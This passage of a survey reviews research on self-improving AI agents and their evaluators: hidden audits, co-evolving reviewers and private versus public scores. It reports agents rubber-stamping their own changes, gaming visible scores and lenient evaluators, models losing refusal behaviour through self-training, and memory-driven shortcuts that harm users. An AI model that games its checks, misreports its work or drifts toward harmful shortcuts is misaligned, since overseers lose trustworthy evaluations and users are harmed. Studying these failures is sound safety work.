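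The same judge did much better when the website had to meet five visible requirements, such as containing a form and having exactly three steps, and it accepted no useless changes. The agent's own verdicts were still wrong half the time, because it approved everything without checking. The judge's improvement fits EvilGenie, in which language models were good at recognising cheating in short programs that they could read in full. A better judge helps when it has access to the relevant evidence, but otherwise the loop needs a different source of evidence.

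The contrast may be sharper in this simulator than elsewhere, because its designers chose how much each feature matters, and other choices would have changed how often plausible ideas failed. Park and Choi cite large online experiments in which most ideas that experts found plausible also failed to improve the metric. Those experiments support the direction of Park and Choi's result but not its size, which comes from one agent model and three runs per method.

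### How little outside information is enough

Guo and colleagues first tried to improve the agents' own tests. One rule let the model change its tests only by making them stricter, and another required the new program to beat a trivial one. On Breakout, each rule gave worse final results than no rule for four of six models. A model can make its tests stricter on the wrong conditions, and a program that has lost most of its skill can still beat a trivial one.

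They then added a hidden audit, which they call a Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL). It runs the current program and the new one on a fixed set of games that the agent cannot see. If *b* is the current program's score and *c* the new one's, SEAL accepts the change when

*c* ≥ *b* − max(*δ*, *ρ*|*b*|),

where *δ* and *ρ* set how large a drop it tolerates. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted the change. After a rejection, the old program and its tests both return.

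On Breakout, this raised the average final score of all six models. Gemini 3 Flash improved the most, from 7.9 to 30.0, about the level of a human player. In three other games, final scores improved in 9 of 12 comparisons and were equal in two. Showing the agent the audit scores helped none of the six models and lowered the average for five. With only three runs each, some of these differences may be due to chance. Agents that see the scores can adapt to the audit, which turns it into another target.

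In the website experiment, one bit of feedback per change, accept or reject, was also enough. The final websites averaged 110.0 simulated sign-ups with that feedback alone, compared with 113.0 when the agent also saw the numbers. The agents needed very little feedback, but it had to come from measuring the right thing. That is easy with a video game that keeps score or a simulator that responds at once. Real sign-ups take time to arrive and vary by chance, so a rule that accepts only measured gains would reject many real improvements.

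An outside measure can also be wrong. In one SEAL run, a new program raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the score under deployment conditions from 17.6 to 13.8. In the website experiment, the simulator rewarded the agent for removing email verification. The judge had objected that this would only add unverified sign-ups, which was probably right for a real business, but the simulator counted the objection as an error.

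*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) raises two further concerns about SEAL. When a hidden audit judges many proposals, there must be a separate reason to trust that it stays valid, because the loop can gradually select changes that suit the audit's particular games. Passing the audit also doesn't guarantee steady improvement, because the rule tolerates small losses and compares each change with the latest accepted program rather than the best one so far. If the tolerance were 5%, ten accepted changes in a row could reduce the audit score by about 40%.

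### Keeping the old version

Some of SEAL's benefit comes from restoring the old program after a rejection, which a loop can also do with its own tests. Guo and colleagues compared the two on Breakout with the same number of proposals for each method:

| Model | Keep every change | Restore after failing own tests | Restore after failing hidden audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
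| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Average | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

SEAL gained 7.7 points on average, of which 6.2 were available without any outside check. The hidden audit's advantage was therefore much smaller than in the main experiment, which did not equalise the number of proposals. The comparison is only a pilot, but it suggests that an agent's own tests are more useful when it can return to an earlier version. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) concludes that a loop should run without a human only if it keeps the old version and someone has measured the strength of its verifier.

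However, Park and Choi acknowledge that going back after every failure can prevent decline but still leave the search at a local optimum. In a longer run, SEAL accepted two early programs and then rejected all 19 later ones, so the search ended with a score of 13.8. A run that kept every change ended at 12.2, but one of its earlier programs scored 18.1. Accepting only measured gains also blocks routine maintenance, which makes later work easier but doesn't increase sign-ups right away.

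Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital found a way to reduce this conflict. In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repeatedly revised their own instructions for finding symptoms in medical records. The symptoms were shortness of breath (23% of patients), chest pain (12%) and brain fog from long COVID (3%). The group's own account, MGH CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), reports that the share of real cases the system found swung between 100% and zero from one revision to the next. The swings were worst for the rarest symptom.

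At one point, the system was 95% accurate on brain fog while finding no cases. If 30 of 1,000 patients have a condition, a program that always answers "no" is right 97% of the time. Accuracy counts all patients equally, so when cases are rare, missing all of them barely lowers it.

The group first added a guiding agent that watched the process and intervened when something went wrong, but its interventions made the system swing more widely between reporting too few cases and too many. When the system became too cautious, the agent pushed it to report more. The system then reported too many, and the next correction went too far the other way.

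The remedy that worked was a selector agent that chose the best of all the versions at the end. With the selector, the system outperformed word lists written by experts by 331% for brain fog and 7% for chest pain. The first figure is probably so high largely because the starting point was low. The selector also seems to have judged versions by their F1 score on labelled records instead of by accuracy. F1 is zero when a system finds no cases, so part of the selector's success may come from the change of measure.

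Choosing a version only at the end lets the search pass through bad versions without having to keep the last one. This suits development work, where no patient depends on the intermediate versions. An agent already in use needs a check before each change takes effect, or at least a stable version to serve users while the search continues elsewhere. The final choice also favors versions that scored well by luck, especially when cases are rare, since a sample of 200 records would contain only about six cases of brain fog.

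### Agents that become less safe as they improve

A loop can also lose something that none of its scores measures. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls self-improvement that leads to unintended harm "misevolution". The researchers studied changes to a model's weights, memory, tools and workflow, and found problems with all four.

In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned, while its weights stayed the same. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of those requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases after the three rounds, the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

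An agent can also learn shortcuts from its memory of past actions. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent with a record of well-rated actions receives a new request. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models of the time repeated what had worked before, even though this harmed the user or the business. One medical agent, which had a record of successfully reassuring people, suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. A customer service agent could learn that refunds bring good ratings and start offering refunds to people who hadn't asked.

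A self-improving model can become less safe gradually. Shao and colleagues trained models with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them. They ran a separate safety test every 10 steps over 200 steps of training, and safety declined as training went on. The training score did not reflect this decline. Occasional testing was enough to detect it, but testing alone does not reverse it.

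*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to correct such a decline during training. It adds a supervisor, a separate language model, to Absolute Zero and a similar method, R-Zero. The supervisor can comment on the proposed task, the model's plan and reasoning, its answer, and the results of running the code. It points out errors and risks without giving solutions. ANCHOR then adds a summary of the comments to the model's instructions for the next step.

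The table shows how often attempts to elicit harmful answers succeeded, and how often the models resisted the kind of shortcut that Shao and colleagues had found. Lower is better for attacks and higher is better for resistance:

| Starting model | Attacks: before | Self-trained | With ANCHOR | Resistance: before | Self-trained | With ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 15.6% | 24.1% | 22.5% | 53.7% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
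| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.9% | 19.7% | 19.1% | 56.1% | 36.6% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 18.2% | 21.1% | 16.2% | 58.5% | 53.7% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 13.7% | 15.6% | 13.9% | 73.2% | 65.9% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 16.0% | 10.0% | 56.1% | 29.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 12.8% | 7.9% | 61.0% | 34.1% | 73.2% |

ANCHOR reduced successful attacks on all six models compared with self-training alone. But two models remained easier to attack than before self-training, one of them only slightly, and three remained less resistant to shortcuts. Self-training alone made attacks less successful on three of the models, so it doesn't always make models less safe. Every resistance score is a multiple of 1/41, which suggests a test of only 41 questions, with each answer worth 2.4 points. The large gains for the two Qwen3 models are convincing, but several of the smaller differences may be noise.

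Compared with self-training alone, ANCHOR lowered average coding scores for two models and mathematics scores for three, but never by more than 1.8 points. A fixed safety prompt, without any supervisor, achieved about a third of ANCHOR's reduction in attacks on the two Qwen3 models. In the main experiment the supervisor reviewed every step, but Shi and colleagues found that reviewing at a low to moderate frequency gave nearly the full benefit.

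Comments on the results of running the code helped most. This agrees with the website experiment, where the source of the evidence mattered more than the quality of the judge. Like the hospital's guiding agent, ANCHOR steers the process while it runs, but ANCHOR's steering helped, possibly because it combines comments from a whole batch of tasks, whereas the guiding agent kept overcorrecting the latest fault.

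ANCHOR can advise the model but cannot reject an update. If the model's training rewards it for ignoring the advice, nothing in the loop restores the earlier weights. ANCHOR's supervisor is also a language model, and it mostly reads the first model's output, so it may share that model's blind spots. A stronger supervisor improved the results, but with diminishing returns. One way to keep improving an evaluator is to test it against fixed ground truth, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine does.

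## The Red Queen Gödel Machine and evaluators that improve with the agent

A self-improvement loop can stop improving because the agents have outgrown their evaluator. Iacob and colleagues searched for agents that write scientific papers, using a language model as the reviewer. In one run with a fixed reviewer, the reviewer ended up accepting all 75 papers in the validation set, far more than human reviewers would, so a better writer could no longer outscore a worse one.

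This is evaluator saturation, and it looks the same as a local optimum on a score curve. At a local optimum, some better designs would score higher, but the search fails to reach them. Larger changes or an archive may help. With a saturated evaluator, the search can find a better design but can't select it by score, because it scores no higher than the others, and trying more candidates only produces more ties.

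An evaluator that is too harsh causes the same problem. Suppose a reviewer accepts 1% of one writer's papers and 2% of another's. If each submits 50 papers, the better writer has less than an even chance of getting more acceptances.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence of saturation. In its system, one language model invents tasks, another answers them and a third judges the answers. A version with a fixed judge kept pace with the full system for three rounds and then levelled off. It ended 1.7 points below the full system on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points below it on open-ended tasks, such as creative writing.

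### How the system replaces its evaluator

The Red Queen Gödel Machine periodically replaces its evaluator with a better one that its search has produced. Its name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis, the biologist Leigh Van Valen's 1973 proposal that species evolve against each other rather than towards a fixed standard.

Every version in the archive is a workspace that contains a task agent, such as a paper writer, and an evaluator, such as a reviewer. It also contains a meta-agent that can edit all of this code, including its own, as in *Hyperagents*. The search runs in epochs:

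1. The system freezes the current evaluator for the whole epoch.
2. It creates and tests new workspaces, choosing among them by clade score and Thompson sampling, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does. Each test ends in a pass or a fail. A paper passes if the frozen reviewer accepts it.
3. At a checkpoint, the system compares the current evaluator with challengers from the archive. It uses a ground-truth anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For reviewers, these are human-written papers with known conference decisions.
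4. It promotes the candidate with the highest cautious estimate of accuracy on the anchor. The current evaluator wins ties.
5. If the evaluator has changed, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one and recalculates the clade scores. Results on the anchor stay.

The cautious estimate is the 5th percentile of a candidate's plausible accuracies, so a few lucky results aren't enough for a challenger to take over. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also uses a low percentile to choose its final agent.

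### Why each step is needed

Freezing the evaluator makes scores comparable. If the evaluator could change at any moment, an agent tested by a stricter version would score lower than an equally good agent tested by a more lenient one.

The anchor prevents the evaluator from drifting. The writer and the reviewer share a workspace, so without an anchor the easiest way to raise the writer's score would be to make the reviewer more lenient. In a blog post about the system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues call the anchor a floor, because improvement is meaningless if the target can change.

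A made-up example shows why the old scores have to go. Writers P and Q each have 60 results from an old reviewer and 20 from a new, stricter one:

| Writer | Old reviewer | New reviewer | All results combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 48 of 60 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 54 of 80 (68%) |
| Q | 36 of 60 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |

The new reviewer clearly prefers Q, but a search that combines all the results would keep building on P.

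Iacob and colleagues ran a control that kept the old scores. They measured the rank correlation between the order of the agents before and after each replacement of the reviewer, where 1 means the order did not change. The correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher in the control. When the system deleted old scores, the correlation settled well below 1 and did not recover, although the strongest line of agents survived. In the control, outdated results also piled up until the system stopped replacing its reviewer.

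The control confirms that a new evaluator has little influence unless the old scores are deleted. It doesn't establish that the new ordering leads to better agents. The reviewers reached 95.0% accuracy on the anchor with deletion and 92.9% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. The writers' scores came from different reviewers, so they aren't comparable.

Deletion means old agents need new tests, which could take a lot of computation. The system therefore retests an old agent only when the search returns to it, and it doubles the interval between checkpoints. The main runs had a budget of 12,288 evaluations. With checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 8,192 evaluations, the system would redo at most about 16,000 results. If it could replace the evaluator after every evaluation, the worst case would be over 75 million. Doubling also means that the system uses the last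 evaluator, which should be the best, for the final third of the search.

Replacing the evaluator may also help with local optima, because a design that beats all its neighbours under one evaluator may not do so under the next. The change can raise the rank of agents that scored poorly before, but it can also lower the rank of a useful stepping stone. The experiments did not separate these effects from saturation.

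### Results in coding

The baseline in the main experiments combined *Hyperagents* with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search and kept its evaluators fixed. In the coding experiments, both the baseline and the Red Queen Gödel Machine ran the usual Polyglot tests. The Red Queen Gödel Machine also evolved a code reviewer, anchored to pull requests (proposed code changes) that human reviewers had accepted or rejected.

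The Red Queen Gödel Machine needed 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens than the baseline to find its best coders. A likely reason is that 90% of the accepted edits changed code used by both the coder and the reviewer, so one edit could improve both. Running the reviewer also takes little compute, since it starts out as a single query to a model, whereas a coding test involves many steps of editing and running programs. The coders were hardly better than the baseline's, solving 119 of 166 held-out tasks compared with 116.

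In October 2026, Iacob and colleagues added results on DeepSWE, a benchmark with rewritten tasks that models cannot have memorised. At low reasoning effort, the Red Queen Gödel Machine's coder passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks and the baseline's passed 75.0%. At high effort, the figures were 85.7% and 82.1%. These rates are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests a test of only 28 tasks and leads of one or two tasks. The Red Queen Gödel Machine also used 37% more tokens than the baseline before it found its best coder, so the saving on Polyglot may not be typical.

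The DeepSWE reviewer did develop a sensible method. It began as a single model call that read the task and the proposed change. In the line that led to the best coder, it first requested relevant project files, and then had to support every rejection with a specific call that would fail. Such a reviewer could catch some of the coherence failures that single-feature tests miss.

### Results in paper writing

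The clearest gains came in paper writing, where no test suite can check the result. Each writer produced 100 papers, and four model reviewers judged them all:

| Reviewer | Baseline writer | Red Queen writer, similar search cost | Red Queen writer, best found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's prompt | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| From *Hyperagents* | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| From the baseline search | 64% | 81% | 86% |
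| From the Red Queen search | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

At a similar search cost, the new system's writer had 1.78 times the baseline's acceptance rate, and the best writer had 1.86 times. One of the four reviewers came from the same search as these writers, but excluding that reviewer only lowers the ratios to about 1.6 and 1.7.

The comparison is weaker evidence for changing evaluators than it seems, because the baseline used an unusually poor evaluator. Sakana AI's reviewer guided the baseline's writer during the search and accepted only 1% of the resulting papers. Iacob and colleagues consider this reviewer too harsh to give a useful signal. Part of the improvement may therefore come from having a usable reviewer, whether or not it changes. Comparing against a fixed reviewer of moderate strictness would have been a fairer test.

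Finding the best writer also took five times as many tokens as finding the one from the search of similar size, and it scored less than two points higher. Iacob and colleagues expect the benefits of co-evolution to compound over longer searches, but there is little sign of that in these figures.

### Results in proof writing

In mathematics, the agents wrote proofs for 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three model graders marked each proof out of 7:

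| Prover | Average mark | At least 6 of 7 | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | 4.07 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Baseline | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, best across both roles | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, best at proofs | 4.33 | 61.7% | 48.3% |

The best prover had the highest average mark, but the hand-built prover still produced more complete proofs. A nearly complete proof is worth 6 points in an Olympiad, but it may be worth much less to a mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true.

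The best prover averages higher than the hand-built one only when the average includes a grader from the same search as the prover. That grader gave the best prover 4.95, while the two independent graders gave it 3.85 and 4.20. Without the related grader, the best prover averages 4.03 and the hand-built one 4.08.

One explanation is that the prover learned to score well with this particular grader, which would be an ordinary case of Goodhart's law. Another is that the grader correctly gives high scores to good proofs that the other graders undervalue, since it was the most accurate of the three on proofs that people had graded. The grader's largest single improvement came when it stopped marking proofs down for being terse. Human grades for the new proofs would show which explanation is right, but nobody collected any.

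In a separate experiment with a different model, provers from the full system averaged 3.60 out of 7, compared with 2.64 when the evaluators never changed. This gives some support for replacing evaluators, but the error margins were wide and overlapped.

### A reviewer that favoured machine-written papers

The reviewer from the baseline search agreed with 88% of the human decisions on held-out human-written papers, more than any other reviewer. But it accepted only 45% of those papers, compared with 64% to 86% of the papers that the AI writers produced, a rate 1.42 to 1.91 times as high.

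Iacob and colleagues attribute this to self-preference bias, the tendency of language models to favour text like their own. The ratio shows bias only if the machine-written papers were no better than the human ones, which seems a safe assumption. The machine writers worked from the titles and abstracts of real papers and started without tools for running experiments, so many of the detailed results in their papers were probably invented.

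The anchor could not correct the bias because it contained no machine-written papers. The remedy was to change the reviewer's objective at the end of an epoch. The system collected the machine-written papers that the outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer's score became

*Q* = ½*p*₊ + ¼*p*₋ + ¼*r*,

where *p*₊ is its accuracy on human papers that the conference accepted, *p*₋ its accuracy on human papers that the conference rejected, and *r* the share of the collected machine-written papers that it rejects.

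A reviewer that rejects everything scores only 0.5, because *p*₊ is zero, and one that accepts everything also scores 0.5. A reviewer that correctly judges 80% of each kind of human paper and rejects 70% of the collected papers scores 0.775.

The search found a reviewer that accepted 32% of human papers and about 30% of papers by the new system's writers. One of its evolved instructions was "Do not be swayed by fluent writing alone." It was 80% accurate on human papers, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced.

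This is a reasonable repair for now, but the new term assumes that every machine-written paper in the collection deserves rejection. If a writer produced an excellent paper, the system would penalise any reviewer that recognised its quality. The term also rewards reviewers for detecting an artificial style, regardless of quality, so writers could raise their scores by sounding more human.

### The limits of a fixed anchor

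No human experts judged the generated papers, so the 1.78 and 1.86 measure only success with model reviewers. These reviewers disagree sharply; one accepted 2% of a writer's papers and another accepted 81% of the same papers. The improvement is real in that all four reviewers preferred the new writers, but if language models in general overrate confident claims, all four will too. Having researchers grade a few dozen papers without knowing which system wrote each one would be a much stronger test.

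More fundamentally, the anchor limits what an evaluator can learn to value. Conference decisions reflect what human reviewers appreciated in past submissions, including the reviewers' mistakes. An evaluator that correctly recognized the value of a wrongly rejected paper would lose accuracy on the anchor.

The anchor can also become saturated. Iacob and colleagues prove that if the system compares evaluators exactly on *N* equally weighted examples, it can replace the evaluator at most *N* times, because each new evaluator must get at least one more example right. Once an evaluator gets them all right, nothing can replace it, so it reaches the same kind of ceiling that the system was supposed to remove for the agents. Other guarantees in the paper cover only the search within an epoch, so they don't ensure that agents keep improving from one evaluator to the next.

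In their blog post, Iacob and colleagues propose adding richer objectives and using the anchor as a constraint, "demoted from target to guardrail". For example, a reviewer might need at least 80% accuracy on the anchor to qualify, and other criteria would decide among the reviewers that qualify. This threshold would work like the minimal criterion in novelty search, and evaluators would be under less pressure to copy every past decision.

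The reviewer experiment was only a partial solution, because its score is a weighted sum in which human decisions still count for three-quarters. A reviewer can also offset a loss on one part with a gain on another, for example by losing ten points of accuracy on rejected human papers but rejecting ten points more of the machine-written ones. A true constraint would rule out such trades below the pass mark. It would not settle where the richer objectives should come from, and any added objective is another proxy that the search can exploit.

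### Evaluators that learn without known answers

Some related systems have no anchor. In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to both write and evaluate research reports. As evaluator, the model chooses the criteria for each report and earns a reward when several reports written under the same criteria reach consistent conclusions, whether or not those conclusions are correct.

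The complete system used a fixed controller to restrict which criteria the evaluator could choose, and it improved the reports. When Zhu and colleagues stopped training the model as a writer but kept training it as an evaluator, it exploited its reward by choosing superficial criteria that produced uniform reports. The share of valid citations fell sharply. Careful citation makes reports vary more, so the evaluator received a higher reward when its criteria did not require it.

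J-Zero also updates its judge without an anchor, but it uses pairs of answers and assumes in advance which answer in each pair is better. In one kind of pair, an answer from the model trained to answer tasks should beat one from the model trained to invent them. In another, an answer built from solutions to smaller subtasks should beat one written in one go.

Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions by asking Claude Opus 4.8 which answer was better. At first it agreed with 88% of the pairs that compared the two models, and later with about 66%. For the pairs built from subtasks, agreement was 21% in the first round, so the judge was mostly learning to prefer the worse answer. Agreement rose above 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70 to 80%, as the model became able to solve the subtasks reliably.

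The system still improved through all ten rounds, which suggests that an evaluator can progress for a while without fresh human labels. However, its judge started as an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model that could already tell fairly well which answers are better. Iacob and colleagues cite another system that co-evolves its metrics with an agent's skills and checks them against known answers, and there too the anchor kept the metrics reliable.

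## How AIDE² selects self-modifications on hidden tests

A loop can also protect its scores by hiding them from the agent. SEAL did this with an audit that vetoed harmful changes to game-playing programs. AIDE² uses hidden scores to choose every change to an AI research agent. Dhruv Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI describe it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (September 2026).

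The agent they set out to improve is a simplified version of AIDE, the tree search that chose a lookup table over a real compiler in SpecBench. As described in *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), the search drafts a few solutions from scratch, debugs the ones that crash, and otherwise improves the best working solution one small change at a time. With GPT-4 Turbo, it beat an average of 51% of the human entrants in 16 Kaggle machine-learning contests. But after the first drafts, the search is close to hill climbing on the score it can see, so it can get stuck at a local optimum or settle on a solution that only looks good.

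### A public score and a private grade

AIDE² consists of two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a task, some existing code and a public score. It edits the code and checks the score until it has spent a fixed number of dollars, which covers both the language model and the computing needed to run its solutions. It then returns one solution, which receives a private score on data that the agent never saw. The agent's grade is its average private score:

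*g*(*a*) = (1/*T*) Σ *r*ₜ(*x*ₜ),

where *T* is the number of tasks, *x*ₜ is the solution that agent *a* returns for task *t*, and *r*ₜ is the private score for that task. AIDE² repeats each task several times and averages the results. The tasks cover training machine-learning models, designing algorithms for contest-style optimisation problems, and improving the harnesses of other agents.

In the outer loop, an outer agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the code of the best one. If the rewrite gets a higher grade, the outer agent edits it next. The outer agent is Weco's production agent, which the company's engineers developed over two years. It runs on Claude Opus 4.7. The research agent runs on the less expensive Gemini 3 Flash because testing a rewrite costs far more than proposing one.

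Selecting on the private grade penalises agents that overfit the public score. Suppose one version's solutions average 0.90 on the public score and 0.60 on the private grade, while another's average 0.80 and 0.70. A loop that selected on the public score would keep the first version and build on whatever made it overfit, whereas AIDE² keeps the second. Over three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the current version on the public score, so the choice of score often mattered. Some of these cases are probably noise, since a version about as good as the current one will often do slightly better on one score and slightly worse on the other.

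The separation protects only the inner loop. The outer agent sees the private grade of every version, so over many attempts it can find changes that happen to suit the private tests. AIDE² has a held-out evaluation of four outside benchmarks that can reveal this.

An agent that can spend more can usually find a better solution by trying more candidates, even if its method is no better. The fixed budget prevents this, so a rewrite has to make better use of the same money. For example, the outer agent proposed several times to take a majority vote among multiple answers, but none of these rewrites was kept. In its analyses, it noted that the extra model calls used up money that could have gone to further search.

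### Seven accepted rewrites in eight days

The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 proposed rewrites. AIDE² accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tests. AIDE² accepted two rewrites in a second run and four in a third, so improvement was repeatable, but seven may be an unusually good result.

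Part of the rise is probably luck, because the grades are noisy and the loop keeps the highest one. Srikanth and colleagues consider differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between runs. If 100 equally good agents had grades with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest grade would be about 0.025 above the average by chance, which is a third of the 0.075 rise. Keeping the highest grade also makes the loop's agent look better relative to the human-built agent, whose grade was not the highest of many.

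As in the greedy version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a lucky grade can also misdirect the rest of the search, because every later rewrite has to beat it. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that a single noisy comparison can do this. Retesting the current version alongside each strong challenger would help but make the run more expensive.

Another part of the rise may come from a repair to the tests. The private scoring script for one task crashed on all its test cases whenever one failed. The final version, called AIDE₈₅ after the step that produced it, includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues find it interesting that the system repaired a broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the repair presumably raised the grade too, since a solution that failed one case could now earn points on the others. If so, selection would have favoured the patch for the same reason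 it would have favoured one that awarded undeserved points. It is also worrying that the agent's code could affect the private scoring at all.

### Results on outside benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues compared four agents on benchmarks that had no influence on the run. AIDE₀ is the starting agent, and AIDE₄₇ is the best version from the first half of the run. Higher is better in every row, and the margins are one standard error:

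| Benchmark | Tasks | AIDE₀ | AIDE₄₇ | AIDE₈₅ | Human-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest optimisation problems) | 10 | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (Kaggle contests) | 22 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 18 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (a physics-based forecasting model) | 1 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

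Both evolved agents beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, which is good evidence that the loop did more than fit its own tests. The weather task is especially interesting because nothing like it appeared in the run.

The comparison with the human-built agent is less one-sided than the paper's "matches or exceeds" might suggest. AIDE₈₅ has a large lead on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent was a weak baseline there, doing no better than AIDE₀. On MLE-Bench the lead is only about one standard error, and on FML-Bench the two are level. On the weather task, both evolved agents found nearly the same improvements in all three of their runs, while the other two agents each found something comparable in at most one of three. This looks like a real gain in reliability, but the evidence comes from a single task.

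The later part of the run added less. Two accepted rewrites separate AIDE₄₇ from AIDE₈₅. Both raised the private grade, but on the outside benchmarks they clearly improved only the ALE-Bench score. The outer loop may have begun to overfit its private tests, although diminishing returns would produce much the same results.

The improvements mostly carried over to stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. With a larger budget on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash running in AIDE₈₅ scored 1858, while Fable 5 running in AIDE₀ scored 1796. On MLE-Bench, however, Fable 5 did about equally well in both agents. In the larger ALE-Bench tests, 48 of AIDE₀'s runs stopped early because their prompts exceeded the model's context window, so some of the gain came from fixing a fault in the starting agent.

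Weco has a commercial interest in these results. According to AI Engineer's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*, customers use Weco's platform for work ranging from fraud detection to optimising GPU kernels. Zhengyao Jiang and Yuxiang Wu, two of the paper's authors, are the company's CEO and CTO. Weco also made the human-built agent. That agent outscored six other research agents on FML-Bench, which suggests it was a fair baseline overall. However, the margins among the leaders were small, and the comparison left out the agent that the benchmark's developers had introduced.

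### Choosing strategies like slot machines

AIDE₀ always improves its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all its solutions can descend from one early draft. AIDE₈₅ uses a different search policy, which the outer loop found by itself. AIDE₈₅ writes its drafts under five strategies: conservative, aggressive rewrite, ensemble, tuned specialist, and robust and simple. Each later solution inherits its parent's strategy label. At every step, the agent chooses a strategy and improves the best solution with that label.

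To choose the strategy, it treats the five labels as the arms of a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. Playing only the machine that has paid best so far may mean missing a better one. AIDE₈₅ mostly uses a rule called UCB1, which in its standard form picks the arm with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln *N* / *n*),

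where *N* is the total number of plays and *n* is the number of plays of that arm. The second term is a bonus for arms with few plays. Suppose there are only two strategies. The conservative one has averaged 0.60 over 40 attempts, and the aggressive one 0.45 over 10. Their values are about 0.60 + 0.44 = 1.04 and 0.45 + 0.88 = 1.33, so the search tries the aggressive strategy next. If that strategy keeps averaging 0.45, it gets 13 more attempts before the search goes back to the conservative one. In 30% of steps, AIDE₈₅ instead picks a strategy at random, favouring those with high best scores.

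This policy can get past the kind of dip in score that stopped hill climbing in the earlier coding-agent example. If the single-process design A were labeled conservative and the planner-and-worker design B aggressive, B could be the best aggressive solution despite scoring lower than A. The search would then improve B whenever it picked the aggressive arm, and could reach C.

The second part of the policy is forking, in which the agent takes the best solution overall every five steps and improves it under a different strategy. When a line of work has stalled, this introduces a new approach without discarding the strong solution. Forking can also reduce variety, because a descendant of the leading solution may become the best one under each strategy in turn. The agent would then be refining versions of the same design under all five strategies. In the ALE-Bench run that Srikanth and colleagues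 show, this had not happened after 60 solutions, and several lines were still active.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the new search policy, because AIDE₈₅ also replaced the full history in its prompts with a short summary. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 7 times shorter than AIDE₀'s on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. When the budget is in dollars, shorter prompts leave money for more search steps. FML-Bench capped the number of steps instead, and AIDE₈₅ still did much better than AIDE₀ there, so extra steps can't explain all of the improvement. The model may also work better with a shorter prompt.

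### Progress without an archive

The outer loop is a hill climber that edits only the best agent so far, rather than using a policy like the one it discovered. It still improved on its best agent seven times. The greedy version of the Darwin Gödel Machine also kept about two-thirds of the full system's gain. These results suggest that a self-improving system can make substantial progress without an archive to branch from.

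One reason may be that a language model can make large changes. A single rewrite in AIDE² can replace an agent's whole search policy. In the earlier example, an outer agent that understood the value of parallel workers could go straight from A to C without keeping B. The outer agent also reads the rejected versions and their grades, so discarded code can still inform later proposals.

An archive might still have helped, because the outer agent could have used it to develop some of the rejected proposals further. Separate populations that occasionally exchange solutions scored 0.021 below the current version, and a rule for deciding when to restart scored 0.078 below. A method of passing scores up from descendants to ancestors, much like the clade scores of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, fell short by only 0.004. Srikanth and colleagues did not run a version with an archive, so the size of any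 benefit is unknown.

### Less reward hacking on unseen tasks

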